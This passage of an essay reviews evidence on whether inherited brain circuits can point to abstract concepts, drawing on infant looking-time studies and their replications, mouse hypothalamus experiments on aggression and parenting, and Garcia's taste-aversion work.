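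None of these measures directly detects a concept. A moth flies towards a lamp without any idea of what a lamp is, and a baby could turn towards faces similarly. A response would be better evidence if it persisted when appearances changed and led to further expectations. For example, a baby with a concept of helping should recognize it both when someone pushes a climber up a hill and when someone returns a lost ball, and might expect the helper to help again.

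### Faces and movement in the first days

Goren and colleagues (1975) and Johnson and colleagues (1991) slowly moved head-shaped patterns past newborns and measured how far the babies turned to follow them. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, newborns follow a schematic face better than a scrambled face, a blank shape, an upside-down face or a pattern with most of its features near the top. Kobylkov and Vallortigara report that the preference for faces appears within minutes of birth, and cite evidence that it exists in the uterus.

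It is less clear which part of the pattern attracts newborns. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns also prefer top-heavy geometric patterns that are not faces, and that by three months they prefer only faces. These findings are compatible if newborns like top-heavy patterns in general but like faces more. A top-heavy preference would still make the human detector cruder than the chick's, which does not depend on how many features are in the upper half.

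Newborns also prefer open eyes to closed ones, a direct gaze to an averted one, and their mother's face to a stranger's. The preference for the mother must be at least partly learned, since genes contain no picture of her. Babies can therefore learn something about faces within days, so a newborn's response is not necessarily inborn. To address this problem, Rosa Salva and colleagues showed human newborns the same photograph of a face and visual noise that they showed to inexperienced chicks. Both preferred the face. Since the chicks could not have learned this preference, it is more plausible that the babies didn't learn it either.

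Mark Johnson, who ran the early chick experiments with Horn, and John Morton proposed a two-stage account of how face recognition develops. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes the two parts:

1. A detector beneath the cortex, called Conspec, responds to the rough geometry of a face and makes the baby look at it. In later versions of the theory, it works from coarse visual detail and stays active throughout life.
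2. A learning system in the cortex, called Conlern, uses the resulting experience to become specialized in recognizing faces.

Other researchers think Conspec is unnecessary because a newborn's visual system favours certain general properties that faces happen to have, such as more features near the top. The two accounts differ on whether evolution shaped the bias specifically for faces. In either case, genes provide a crude preference and the baby learns what particular people look like.

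Newborns also respond to the way animals move. Francesca Simion and colleagues reported in 2008 that two-day-olds looked longer at points of light moving like a walking hen than at points moving at random, and longer at an upright hen than an upside-down one. The babies had never seen a hen, so familiarity with hens cannot explain the preference. It may come from the kind of detector that draws chicks to a walking cat.

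Part of the cortex responds to faces within days of birth. *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth* describes two experiments with babies between 24 and 120 hours old. The researchers shone near-infrared light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen, which indicate nearby brain activity. Fifteen babies contributed data while watching videos of a face playing peek-a-boo or of moving machinery. Areas towards the back of the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, responded selectively to the face. The babies looked at the two kinds of video for almost the same time, 8.9 and 8.5 seconds on average, so longer looking cannot explain the difference in response.

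In the other experiment, with data from nine babies, a moving human arm produced no such response. This is weak evidence against an inborn concept of a person, which should produce a response to arms too, because nine babies are too few to rule out a small response. The experiment is better evidence that the general region that responds to faces is predictable. The response to faces was stronger in older babies. A few days of seeing faces might have strengthened it, but the cortex also matures during those days.

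### Helpers and hinderers

The strongest claim for an inborn social concept comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet show in which a wooden climber with eyes tried and failed to get up a steep hill. One character pushed it up the hill and another pushed it down. After the babies had watched this repeatedly, an experimenter offered them the two characters. Fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds and all twelve 6-month-olds reached for the helper.

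If each baby had chosen at random, at least 14 out of 16 would pick the helper in only about one in 480 such experiments, so chance is a poor explanation for this result taken alone. But the babies could have chosen the helper for some reason other than its kindness. Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced after reaching the top, and found that babies preferred whichever character they had seen with the bouncing.

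Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied to the bouncing explanation by separating the bouncing from a social cue, the climber's gaze towards the top of the hill. She found that babies preferred the helper when the climber's gaze showed where it was trying to go, and concluded that they were evaluating the help. This answered the bouncing explanation well, if other laboratories could reproduce the preference.

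Several studies did not reproduce the preference for helpers. In a related experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, a puppet tried to open a box, and 75% of 9-month-olds chose the puppet that helped over the one that hindered. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat this, neither of which found a reliable preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes a repeat of the original hill experiment, carried out with detailed advice from Hamlin, in which 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. With so few infants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a preference as large as the original one, but the study could have missed a modest one.

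ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories, then attempted a much larger replication. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (ManyBabies 4), researchers in 37 laboratories tested about 1,000 babies and got usable data from 567, who were between 5½ and 10½ months old. The babies watched standardized videos of the hill. Some saw a climber with a goal, while others saw the characters push an inanimate object up or down.

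About 49% of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper. In the version with the object, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. If roughly half the babies saw the climber, the 49% figure is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so the study should have detected a preference much weaker than the one reported in 2007.

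Michael Frank, a psychologist who took part in ManyBabies, argues in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that the 1,000 babies saw only one set of videos, which may have been unsuitable, perhaps because they were too fast. He leaves open whether the original finding was a false positive or the effect is real and researchers don't know how to produce it reliably. The second explanation would also weaken the claim about concepts, because a concept of helping should not depend heavily on the speed of a video.

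Hamlin helped lead the replication and accepted its publication, but she has not abandoned the claim that infants prefer helpful characters. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) cite meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and say that the overall preference remains robust even when studies that failed to find it are included. The meta-analyses are reasonable evidence for some effect, but studies that find nothing are generally less likely to be published, which can inflate a combined estimate.

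Woo and colleagues also ran new experiments with 141 infants over Zoom. A puppet lost its ball, and other puppets either returned it or took it away. The 11-month-olds looked longer at puppets that always helped than at puppets that always hindered. When each puppet acted consistently four times and then out of character once, only one of the planned analyses found a preference for the more helpful puppet. When the out-of-character act came first, the infants showed no preference. They did not look longer at the change in behaviour, so they may not have noticed it.

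Other studies have reported that infants expect a character who helps one individual to help a different one, an expectation that would support the idea that they have a concept. But infants' failure to notice a helper turning nasty is a reason for caution. The Zoom study also measured looking instead of reaching, so it doesn't directly re-establish the original result. In Episode 32 of the podcast *It's Innate*, Hamlin discussed her recent struggles to replicate classic findings, which she has had in the laboratory but not online.

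Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed 5-day-olds pairs of looping videos. One experiment paired a video of one character approaching another with a video of one character avoiding another, and two more paired helping with hindering. The experiments included 90 newborns in total, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*. The newborns looked longer at the approaching and helping videos, but only when the videos showed social interaction.

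The non-social versions make it less likely that the newborns simply preferred one direction of movement. A detector for one animate thing moving towards another could still explain the first experiment, much as a detector for facing animals might explain the female chicks' choices. The helping result is harder to explain this way. Geraci and her co-authors conclude that basic mechanisms for telling helpful from unhelpful acts emerge with very little experience. If they are right, it is odd that much older babies showed no preference for helpful characters in ManyBabies 4, unless babies can look longer at helpful events without going on to reach for helpful characters. A replication in other hospitals, with different videos, would be more informative than further argument about what the newborns understood.

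### Core knowledge and its critics

Hamlin had earlier made a broader claim in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013), which discusses an innate "moral core" that would stay essentially intact throughout life and constrain what people learn about morality. Spelke and Carey similarly propose inborn "core knowledge". In their view, children build later concepts out of it, so not every adult concept has to be inborn.

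The best evidence concerns objects and number. Within a few months of birth, babies look longer when one solid object appears to pass through another than when it stops. Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues reported in 2009 that newborns who heard sequences of a certain number of syllables looked longer at pictures with the same number of shapes. Syllables don't resemble shapes, so an ordinary cue detector for a visual pattern could not produce this response. The response may still reflect a rough sense of quantity, well short of a concept of the number four.

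Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that infants start with slight biases that suit some kinds of input better than others, and that specialized systems develop as infants use them. The development of face perception is good evidence for her view, because newborns prefer top-heavy shapes, not just faces, and this preference narrows to faces within three months. Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that people acquire many distinctively human ways of thinking from their culture, using general processes of attention and learning. She has also argued that some infants who seem to understand other minds are only responding to new sights or to what has captured their attention.

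Recent replications give critics some support. In his post on ManyBabies 4, Frank also mentions preliminary results from another of the consortium's projects, on toddlers' understanding of what other people know. The predicted effect appeared, but the control condition produced an even larger effect that was unexpected. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews a decade of the consortium's work, reports that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone cannot fix the limitations of current methods. These problems make single looking-time studies weak support for richer concepts, but they do not refute core knowledge, particularly about objects and number.

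If Spelke and Carey are right, Turner's argument would lose only some of its examples, because their usual list of inborn concepts doesn't include family, status or death. An inborn concept of an agent could still help genes reach those concepts, by giving Byrnes's "a person is present" signal a better basis than a face detector. But the concept of an agent would also have to form where an inherited circuit could connect to it, and looking times can't show where in the brain it forms.

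### Snakes and spiders

Infants' reactions to snakes and spiders are a simpler test, because we know which inherited reaction to look for. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed 6-month-olds photographs for five seconds each while an eye tracker measured their pupils. They paired each spider with a flower and each snake with a fish, and matched the pairs for colour, size and brightness. Parents wore opaque glasses so they could not react to the pictures. The table shows how much the infants' pupils widened on average.

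| Comparison | Infants | Spider or snake | Flower or fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders and flowers | 16, who saw both | 0.14 mm | 0.03 mm |
| Snakes and fish | The same 16, who saw both | 0.16 mm | 0.16 mm |
| Snakes or fish | 32, half of whom saw each | 0.29 mm | 0.17 mm |

The spider result is fairly clear, but spiders are animals and flowers are not, so the babies may have been responding to animals in general, as Hoehl and colleagues acknowledge. Fish widened the babies' pupils about as much as spiders did, which fits that explanation, but the two sets of pictures differed in brightness, so the results cannot be compared directly.

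When snakes and fish produced the same response, the researchers suggested that arousal from the snakes might have carried over to the fish. They therefore ran the third comparison with separate groups, and the snakes produced the larger response. But if carryover had raised the earlier response to fish, babies who saw only fish should have responded less. Their average was almost unchanged, while the response to snakes rose. The difference between the snake and fish groups was also only just statistically significant, so replication is more important for the snake result than for the spider result.

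Denzer (2018), in a commentary on *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, also objects that the study gives no zoological or fossil evidence that spiders and snakes threatened early primates, and he disputes that wider pupils indicate fear. The second objection is more important here because we would expect the babies' pupils to widen whether they were frightened or merely interested.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Hoehl and colleagues are also better evidence of attention than of fear. Infants as young as five months look preferentially at snakes and spiders. In one study, pairing pictures with fearful faces increased 9-month-olds' attention to spiders but not to flowers, which could help a child learn fear from other people. In another, 6- to 9-month-olds watched moving snakes or elephants while hearing happy or fearful voices. Fear normally increases startle, but the babies startled less while watching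 the snakes, particularly with the fearful voice.

The results are consistent with an inherited bias that makes children notice these animals and perhaps learn about them quickly, but they don't establish an inborn fear. A reaction to a photograph also isn't evidence that genes can reach the learned concept of a spider, which a spoken warning can bring to mind.

### When children understand death

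A photograph cannot test for an inborn reaction to death, because a dead animal may look the same as a sleeping one. Children acquire the ideas involved in understanding death at different ages. They usually grasp early, often by about four, that a dead person cannot come back to life. They also have to learn that a dead body no longer eats, feels or thinks, and that everybody dies. In the industrialized societies where most of this research was done, most children come to understand all three ideas between about five and seven. They tend to understand later that death happens because the body's vital processes fail.

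If genes encoded a direct pointer to the concept of death, aversion to death should appear as children come to understand it. In 2007, the psychologists Virginia Slaughter and Maya Griffiths interviewed children between four and eight. Those with a more mature understanding of death reported less fear of it, even after the researchers controlled for age and general anxiety. The simplest version of a direct pointer predicts the opposite, and the finding supports Pope's side of his argument with the commenter who proposed specifying death by examples.

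The result is not decisive. Slaughter and Griffiths compared different children at one time, so they could not see whether individual children became afraid when they first understood death. A pointer might also respond to only one part of the concept, such as the permanence of death. And a young child who says death is frightening may be thinking of being trapped underground or left alone, in which case understanding death better would remove some of the fear.

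Following the same children for several years would be a stronger test, especially if their families differed in how they talked about death. Researchers would also have to separate fear of one's own death from fear of losing a parent. Long before they understand death, babies cry when a parent leaves. A child who learns that the dead never come back could connect that earlier distress to the new idea without any inherited circuit for detecting death.

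## Experiments on the hypothalamus and brainstem

Researchers can switch off parts of a mouse's brain to find the circuit behind a behavior, which they can't do with a baby who cries when a parent leaves. Mouse experiments therefore provide much more direct evidence about inherited control circuits than babies' looking times do. Most of this evidence is about what the circuits do once triggered, while Turner's argument is about what can trigger them.

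### What each step can establish

Neighbouring neurons in the hypothalamus may do quite different jobs, but they can often be told apart by which genes they use. Researchers pick a gene that is active mainly in the cells they want to study, and use it to make only those cells produce an extra protein. One protein glows when a cell is active, so a tiny microscope can record the activity. Another, channelrhodopsin, opens a channel in the cell's membrane under blue light, so light from an implanted fibre makes the cell fire. A third silences the cell when the mouse receives a particular drug.

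Earlier researchers used electrodes. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* explains that an electric current excites passing nerve fibres as well as the cells at the electrode's tip. The part of the mouse hypothalamus that matters most for attack is about 0.7 mm long and 0.4 mm wide, so it is hard to stimulate with a current without affecting neighbouring areas.

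Recording shows when cells are active, but they may be active only because the animal is already fighting. Switching them on with light can show that their activity produces the behaviour, though perhaps only at a strength that never occurs naturally. Switching them off shows whether the normal behaviour depends on them. None of these steps tests for reward, since the light might force a mouse to attack much as a tap below the knee forces a kick. To test for that, the experimenter lets the mouse control the light. The stimulation is rewarding if the mouse keeps pressing a lever to turn the light on, and aversive if it learns to avoid the part of the cage where the light comes on.

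A learned reaction could pass all of these tests. Suppose a mouse had learned from painful experience to attack rivals. The cells that drive its attacks would still fire during fights, stimulating them with light would trigger attacks, and silencing them would prevent attacks. To show that a circuit is inborn, researchers have to find that it works in animals without the relevant experience, as in the experiments on chicks. Even that may test only part of the circuit. If a virgin male worked to stimulate cells involved in mating, we would know that the connection from those cells to reward doesn't require sexual experience, but not what normally activates the cells.

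### Attack under blue light

In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011), Lin, Boyle and colleagues first compared which neurons are active during fighting and mating in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, or VMHvl. An active neuron starts to copy a gene called c-fos. The copies are in the cell's nucleus after five minutes and outside it about half an hour later, so one slice of brain can show which neurons were active during each of two events. When a male fought twice or mated twice, most of the neurons active the second time had also been active the first time. When he did one and then the other, only 20–30% of the neurons active the second time had also been active the first time.

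The researchers then implanted bundles of fine wires in 30 males. The VMHvl is so small that all the wires reached it in only five of them, and those five provided recordings from 104 neurons. Of these, 18 became more active only with males, 10 only with females, and 25 with both. When a female was present, 14 of the 18 male-only neurons fired below their resting rate, and 12 of those 14 responded to a male before the two animals touched.

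To test whether this activity causes attacks, Lin and colleagues put channelrhodopsin into VMHvl neurons on one side of the brain. When a mouse was alone, the light had little effect, though it occasionally made the mouse explore. With another mouse present, the light made most males attack within five seconds, even though males rarely attack females or castrated males without stimulation.

| What the male met while the light was on | Males that attacked |
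|---|---|
| A female or a castrated male | 11 of 16 |
| An anaesthetized mouse lying still | 6 of 10 |
| An anaesthetized mouse that the experimenter moved | All |
| An inflated glove lying still | 2 of 8 |
| An inflated glove that the experimenter moved | 6 of 8 |

A glove does not resemble a rival, so these neurons seem to produce an urge to attack rather than a judgement that a rival is present. But under the same kind of stimulation, three times as many males attacked the glove when it moved as when it was still. Some other part of the brain was therefore still influencing what they attacked, and movement is the kind of simple pattern that a cue detector responds to.

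Mating could also prevent the light from triggering an attack. Before the male mounted a female, the light made him attack her in more than 80% of trials. During copulation the same light often failed, and even four times as much light worked in only five of seven males. After ejaculation the original level worked again.

The effect of the light depended on the exact location of the infected neurons. The light produced freezing and flight instead of attack when the virus carrying the channelrhodopsin gene had infected neighbouring parts of the ventromedial hypothalamus at least as heavily as the VMHvl. In a separate test, 33 males received a drug that silenced their infected VMHvl neurons. They took longer to attack and fought for less time, and a quarter of them did not attack at all. Their coordination and mating did not change, and eight days after the drug they were as aggressive as before.

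These results are strong evidence that VMHvl neurons help cause attacks. They don't establish which of the neurons' properties are inborn, because the males had sexual experience. Lin and colleagues also measured attacks rather than whether the males would work for the light, so the results concern the drive to attack and not its reward.

Yang and colleagues (2017) describe aggression as innate in the sense that animals can display it without training. In males that lived alone, activating VMHvl neurons that carry the progesterone receptor triggered aggression even without sex hormones from the testes, the ability to sense pheromones, or an opponent. In males that lived in groups and were placed in another male's cage, activating these neurons triggered aggression only if the males could not sense pheromones. Pheromones can therefore prevent an attack even while the neurons that drive it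 are active.

Smell also helps to protect females. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* describes a substance that makes males less aggressive towards an intruder that carries it. Males that met an intruder rubbed with female tears tended to have fewer active VMHvl neurons, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it is uncertain whether the tears work through this region. A receptor for one chemical is among the simplest cue detectors that genes could build, and it works without a concept of a female.

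### Mating and the care of pups

The medial preoptic area, near the front of the hypothalamus, contains neurons involved in both mating and parenting. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, a 2026 review, describes neurons there that carry a receptor called Tacr1. When experimenters stimulated these neurons in male mice, the mice mounted females and even inanimate objects. The stimulation also shortened the time before males could ejaculate again.

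These neurons receive signals from a neighbouring region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, where the pattern of activity depends on the other animal's sex. Damage to that region impairs both a male's sniffing of a potential mate and his copulation, whereas damage to the preoptic area impairs only copulation. The bed nucleus thus helps to identify a mate, and the preoptic neurons respond to its signals by triggering mating. Stimulating the preoptic neurons directly bypasses the identification, as did the light that made males attack a glove.

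Attack and mating aren't cleanly separated either. According to the article on female tears, weak stimulation of one group of VMHvl neurons made males mount, stronger stimulation produced both mounting and attack, and the strongest produced only attack. It would be a mistake to assume that each neuron triggers only one behaviour, let alone that it represents one concept.

The preoptic area's role in parenting is clearer. In 2014 Wu and colleagues identified neurons there that produce a signalling molecule called galanin and are often active after mice have cared for pups. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that destroying these neurons severely impaired parental behaviour in both sexes. Stimulating them in virgin males, which often kill pups, suppressed the attacks. Kohl and colleagues later traced two-way connections between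 these neurons and regions that carry pheromone signals, release oxytocin or use dopamine.

A male that would have killed pups may start carrying them back to the nest once he has mated and lived with a female, according to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*. The experience seems mostly to change which of two existing reactions a pup sets off, rather than teach him how to carry one. The experiment on virgin males supports this, since their galanin neurons could already stop attacks on pups.

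This is only part of what we want to explain about a person's love for their children. Mouse mothers also retrieve pups that are not their own, so the circuit doesn't need to identify family members. An inherited change in how a parent reacts to infants in general could still lead the parent to spend many hours with one particular infant, and the brain could learn to recognize and value that infant during this time.

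### How a pup's cry acquires its effect

A mouse pup that has strayed from the nest makes ultrasonic calls. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* notes that a recording of these calls is enough to draw a mother towards the loudspeaker. It also states that virgin females without experience of pups typically don't retrieve them reliably, but can become expert after several days with a mother and her litter. This conflicts with the review of the preoptic area, which treats retrieval as something female mice always do. The two papers may describe different strains or tests, but if the first paper is right, a female's reaction to the calls depends heavily on experience.

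*Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* suggests how the reaction develops. The researchers housed virgin females with experienced mothers and pups for four days, recorded from the virgins' left auditory cortex, and tested each day whether they would retrieve a pup. Cortical responses to recorded pup calls grew until the day the female began to retrieve. In other females, they recorded from the paraventricular nucleus, part of the hypothalamus that contains oxytocin neurons.

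At first, pup distress calls did not activate the paraventricular nucleus, but certain events in the shared cage did, at times when abandoned pups would be calling. The calls would then reach the female's auditory cortex while oxytocin was available to strengthen its response. Earlier work had found that oxytocin amplifies the left auditory cortex's response to these calls.

This is close to a trained link. The hypothalamus responds to some events from the start and supplies a teaching signal, which gives a sound that did not activate the hypothalamus an effect on behaviour. The main difference from Byrnes's model is that some of the change happens in the cortex's own response to the sound, whereas his predictors learn from cortical activity without having to alter it. The cortical response grows as the female learns to retrieve, but this correlation does not by itself show that she retrieves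 because her cortex has changed.

The female may inherit part of her response to pup calls. *Hearing Vocalizations during First Social Experience with Pups Increase Bdnf Transcription* discusses "open genetic programs", in which an inherited behaviour needs experience to refine it. It criticises researchers who accept that the circuits producing parental behaviour can change but assume that the brain's representations of infant cues are tuned before any experience. Genes might, for example, provide a sensitivity to a narrow range of typical calls, which experience then widens to the variety that real pups make. Such a small initial bias would be much easier to inherit than a finished category of "a pup in distress".

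### A need for company

The brain could also regulate social contact as it does food, with a circuit that tracks how long an animal has gone without it. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, starts from this comparison. Neurons in the hypothalamus monitor needs such as food, water and sleep. The longer an animal goes without one of these, the harder it works to get it, and it stops when it has had enough. Social isolation is unpleasant and harmful in many species, and the unpleasantness may similarly drive the animal to look for company.

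If an inherited circuit does this, it could supply what Kulveit's account of family love lacked, a signal more specific to company than the calm that a warm bath also brings. A child could learn to seek out whichever people turn the alarm off. But no organ carries information about company the way the stomach and blood do about food, so the circuit would have to rely on cues such as touch, smell or sound. Because a stranger may provide these as well as a sister does, the preference for the sister would have to come from learning.

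The need for social contact may also not be a single quantity. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, found that the effects of isolation in mice depend on sex and context. Hunger also affects behaviour differently in different settings, so this doesn't refute the comparison with hunger, but it makes it less likely that the need depends only on hours spent alone.

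People who spend long periods in isolation become more anxious, sleep worse and think less clearly. These effects make it plausible that humans have a comparable need. But people may also suffer from isolation because of what they believe about being left alone, so the effects don't show where the need comes from.

### Neurons that respond to watching a fight

So far, nothing in these experiments requires genes to reach an abstract concept. A 2023 experiment by Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and colleagues, described in *Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023), comes closest. The researchers let a male mouse attack an intruder while another male watched through a transparent divider. Nearly the same set of VMHvl neurons was active in fighters and onlookers. The onlookers' neurons fired only when the onlookers were facing the fight, and did not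 respond in the dark.

The neurons also responded in mice that had never seen or joined a fight. They did not respond when the mice watched others sniffing, grooming or running on a wheel. Silencing the neurons cut the mice's attacks and threatening displays to a third of the usual number. Activating them made the mice attack male intruders three times as often, attack females, and rattle their tails at their own reflection.

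A fighting mouse's neurons respond mainly to smell, while those of a mouse watching the fight respond to sight. A group of cells that responds in both situations seems to represent aggression itself, regardless of who is fighting or which sense detects it. If so, it would be something like an inborn concept in a predictable place, and Turner's argument would not apply to it.

Later work supports the basic finding but not the claim that the response is inborn. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* notes that the earlier evidence came from a fairly small sample of VMHvl neurons. The researchers recorded a different group of neurons in mice that first fought and then watched a fight, and the activity built up and persisted in both situations. A program could also use a component of the activity recorded during watching to recognize attacks the mouse either saw or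 made. But these mice had already fought, so they could have learned to respond to the sight of fighting. The case for an inborn response therefore depends on the inexperienced mice in the 2023 experiment.

Those mice also have a simpler explanation. Genes might build one detector for the smell of a male and another for the sight of two bodies tumbling, and connect both to the neurons that drive attack. Similarly, a fire alarm rings when a sensor detects smoke or when someone breaks the glass, but nothing in the alarm represents fire. Evidence from chicks makes this explanation more plausible. Inexperienced female chicks can tell two hens that face each other from two that don't, so an inherited visual detector can evidently respond to how two animals are positioned.

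Watching another mouse sniff, groom or run on a wheel does not fully test this explanation, because none of these activities involves two animals moving violently together. An equally energetic but friendly encounter would be a better comparison. Neurons that represent aggression should not respond to it, whereas neurons that detect tumbling bodies should. Experiments could also test whether the neurons respond to the sound of a fight behind a screen, or to an unfamiliar form of attack that shares few movements with the usual one. A mouse with "no experience of fighting" that has lived with its mother and littermates has still seen plenty of moving bodies, and could have learned a good deal about them.

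In *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight*, Careaga quotes a scientist who doubts that "mirror neurons" is the right name, because most evidence connects this part of the hypothalamus with producing aggression and not with anything cognitive. The doubt is reasonable because neurons that prepare a mouse to fight should become active near a fight, since the winner may attack the onlooker next. They could do so without carrying any information about who is doing what to whom.

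Learning also affects how a mouse behaves after watching a fight. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists identify neural pathway underlying contagious aggression*, reports that watching an attack made mice more aggressive later only if they already knew the attacker. The amygdala appears to be involved. Genes cannot specify which mice will be familiar, so even if the sight of fighting triggers an inherited reaction, the lasting effect depends on a learned representation of the attacker.

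### A part of the hypothalamus that changes with experience

By contrast, Remedios and colleagues (2017) recorded many VMHvl neurons in male mice and found that the patterns of activity in response to males and females overlap at first and become clearly separate only after social experience. Telling the sexes apart matters as much to a mouse as anything on Turner's list matters to a person, and pheromones make it fairly easy, so we might have expected this category to be ready-made in the region if any were.

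The finding changes how we should interpret the earlier recordings by Lin and colleagues. Their mice had sexual experience, which may have produced some of the neurons' selectivity for one sex. A researcher who saw only the adult pattern could easily have assumed it was inherited, because the region is ancient and controls instinctive behaviour.

An inexperienced male mouse must already respond differently to males and females in some way, or he would have no reason to start mating with one and fighting the other. We therefore can't yet conclude that mice learn what a male or a female is. Information about sex may reach the hypothalamus from other regions, such as the bed nucleus, and experience may change how strongly it affects the VMHvl. Experience could then be permissive, as it largely is for direction selectivity in ferrets. To test this, researchers could swap the scents of males and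 females during a mouse's first encounters. If experience is instructive, the patterns in the VMHvl should follow whatever the mouse met, but if it is permissive, they should separate in the usual way or not at all.

It is also unclear whether the separated patterns represent the intruder's sex or the male's readiness to attack. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* notes that the largest differences in the activity of one group of VMHvl neurons correspond to the intruder's sex. But males attack only other males, so the activity might reflect a readiness to attack instead. The paper calls the pattern a line attractor, meaning activity that can settle at any of many levels and stay there, which would suit a lasting mood of greater or lesser aggressiveness. Nursing mothers attack intruders of both sexes, so recordings from them can help separate the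 two possibilities. If the patterns reflect motives, experience may change what a male is ready to do with another mouse without changing what he knows about it.

Even on that reading, experience alters activity in a region that Byrnes assigns to the Steering Subsystem. The VMHvl receives signals from the hippocampal system and the septum that could carry information about context, and experimenters can change a mouse's aggression by manipulating these pathways. Signals about a learned situation, such as being in its own territory, could therefore plausibly reach the mouse's attack neurons. Some trained links may also form at the connections onto the hypothalamus, not only in the amygdala or striatum. This counts against a strict division between regions that steer and regions that learn, but supports the general idea that inherited reactions can acquire new triggers.

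The two results are compatible. Some VMHvl neurons may respond to the sight of fighting from the start, while experience reshapes the region's response to males and females. Given the doubts about what the onlookers' neurons detect, cue detectors and learning account for both results. The 2023 experiment is still the best candidate for evidence of something richer than that. I would change my view that cue detectors and learning are enough if, in mice with no experience of fighting, the neurons did not respond to energetic play but did respond to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

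### From mice to people

The parts of these circuits that produce behaviour probably carry over to humans better than the parts that detect other animals. Experimenters have triggered attacks by stimulating the hypothalamus with electric current in rats, cats and monkeys, and with light in mice. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes the hypothalamus as an ancient structure essential for aggression. Humans are unlikely to have lost this machinery altogether, but the mouse evidence does not show that the same cell types do the same jobs in humans.

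The comparison between mice and people is weakest for smell. Mice detect many pheromones with the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that appears not to work in adult humans. We can therefore learn little about why a person wouldn't attack a colleague from a chemical in tears that calms male mice. People rely far more on faces, voices and language, so if genes give our attack or parenting circuits any cue detectors, most of them probably respond to sights and sounds.

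The watching mice make such a change of senses easier to believe, because their neurons responded to vision even though smell drives them during a fight. Shah suggests that humans may have similar neurons. But the mice were close to two animals in plain view, and the response disappeared when the lights went out. The result therefore doesn't explain how Rita's remark about politics can sting over the phone, when the listener can't see her.

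## Animal experiments on bodily signals and learned cues

According to Kulveit, Rita's remark stings because the listener's brain has learned to connect such remarks with changes in the body. Rats can learn a similar connection, such as that a flavour, a noise or a metal lever comes before a change in how they feel. Experimenters can then alter the body, or the brain cells that carry signals about it, and see whether the rat's reaction to the cue changes.

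### Why nausea attaches to tastes

In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia looked for effects of low doses of radiation on rats and found hardly any. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that the rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber but not from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia and his colleagues suspected that the water in the chamber tasted slightly different. When they flavoured it with saccharin, the rats drank much less.

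*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) compared taste with other cues. Each time a rat licked a spout, it got saccharin-flavoured water and set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some rats ill with lithium or radiation and gave others a shock to the feet. When the cues were later tested separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

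The rats' avoidance depended on the match between the cue and the punishment. If tastes were just easier to learn about, both groups would have avoided the taste. If illness were just a stronger punishment, the rats that had been ill would have avoided both cues more. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, so he and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats that were shocked learned to avoid pellets by size, and rats that were made ill learned to avoid them by taste.

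Neither experiment had a control group to rule out another explanation. Illness might make a rat wary of any unfamiliar taste, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises, without the rat learning which cue came before which punishment. Domjan and his student Van Miller found both kinds of wariness, but the effect of shock was gone after five minutes and the effect of illness after six hours.

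They then ran an experiment whose results this wariness could not explain. Each rat received one cue, either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either illness or shock. The next day it received the other punishment with no cue, so all these rats had experienced both. Four days later, rats almost completely avoided the taste if it had come before illness and the light if it had come before shock. Rats given the other two combinations showed no sign of learning.

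Adult rats have eaten thousands of times, so they might have learned that upset stomachs tend to follow food. Domjan's laboratory therefore tested pups one day after birth. Newborn rats can't see or hear, so the researchers used floor texture in place of a light. The pups still associated illness with taste and shock with texture. An inherited bias probably explains this, though the pups could conceivably have learned it in the womb. The evidence comes from few laboratories. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers that used the full design, five of them from his own group.

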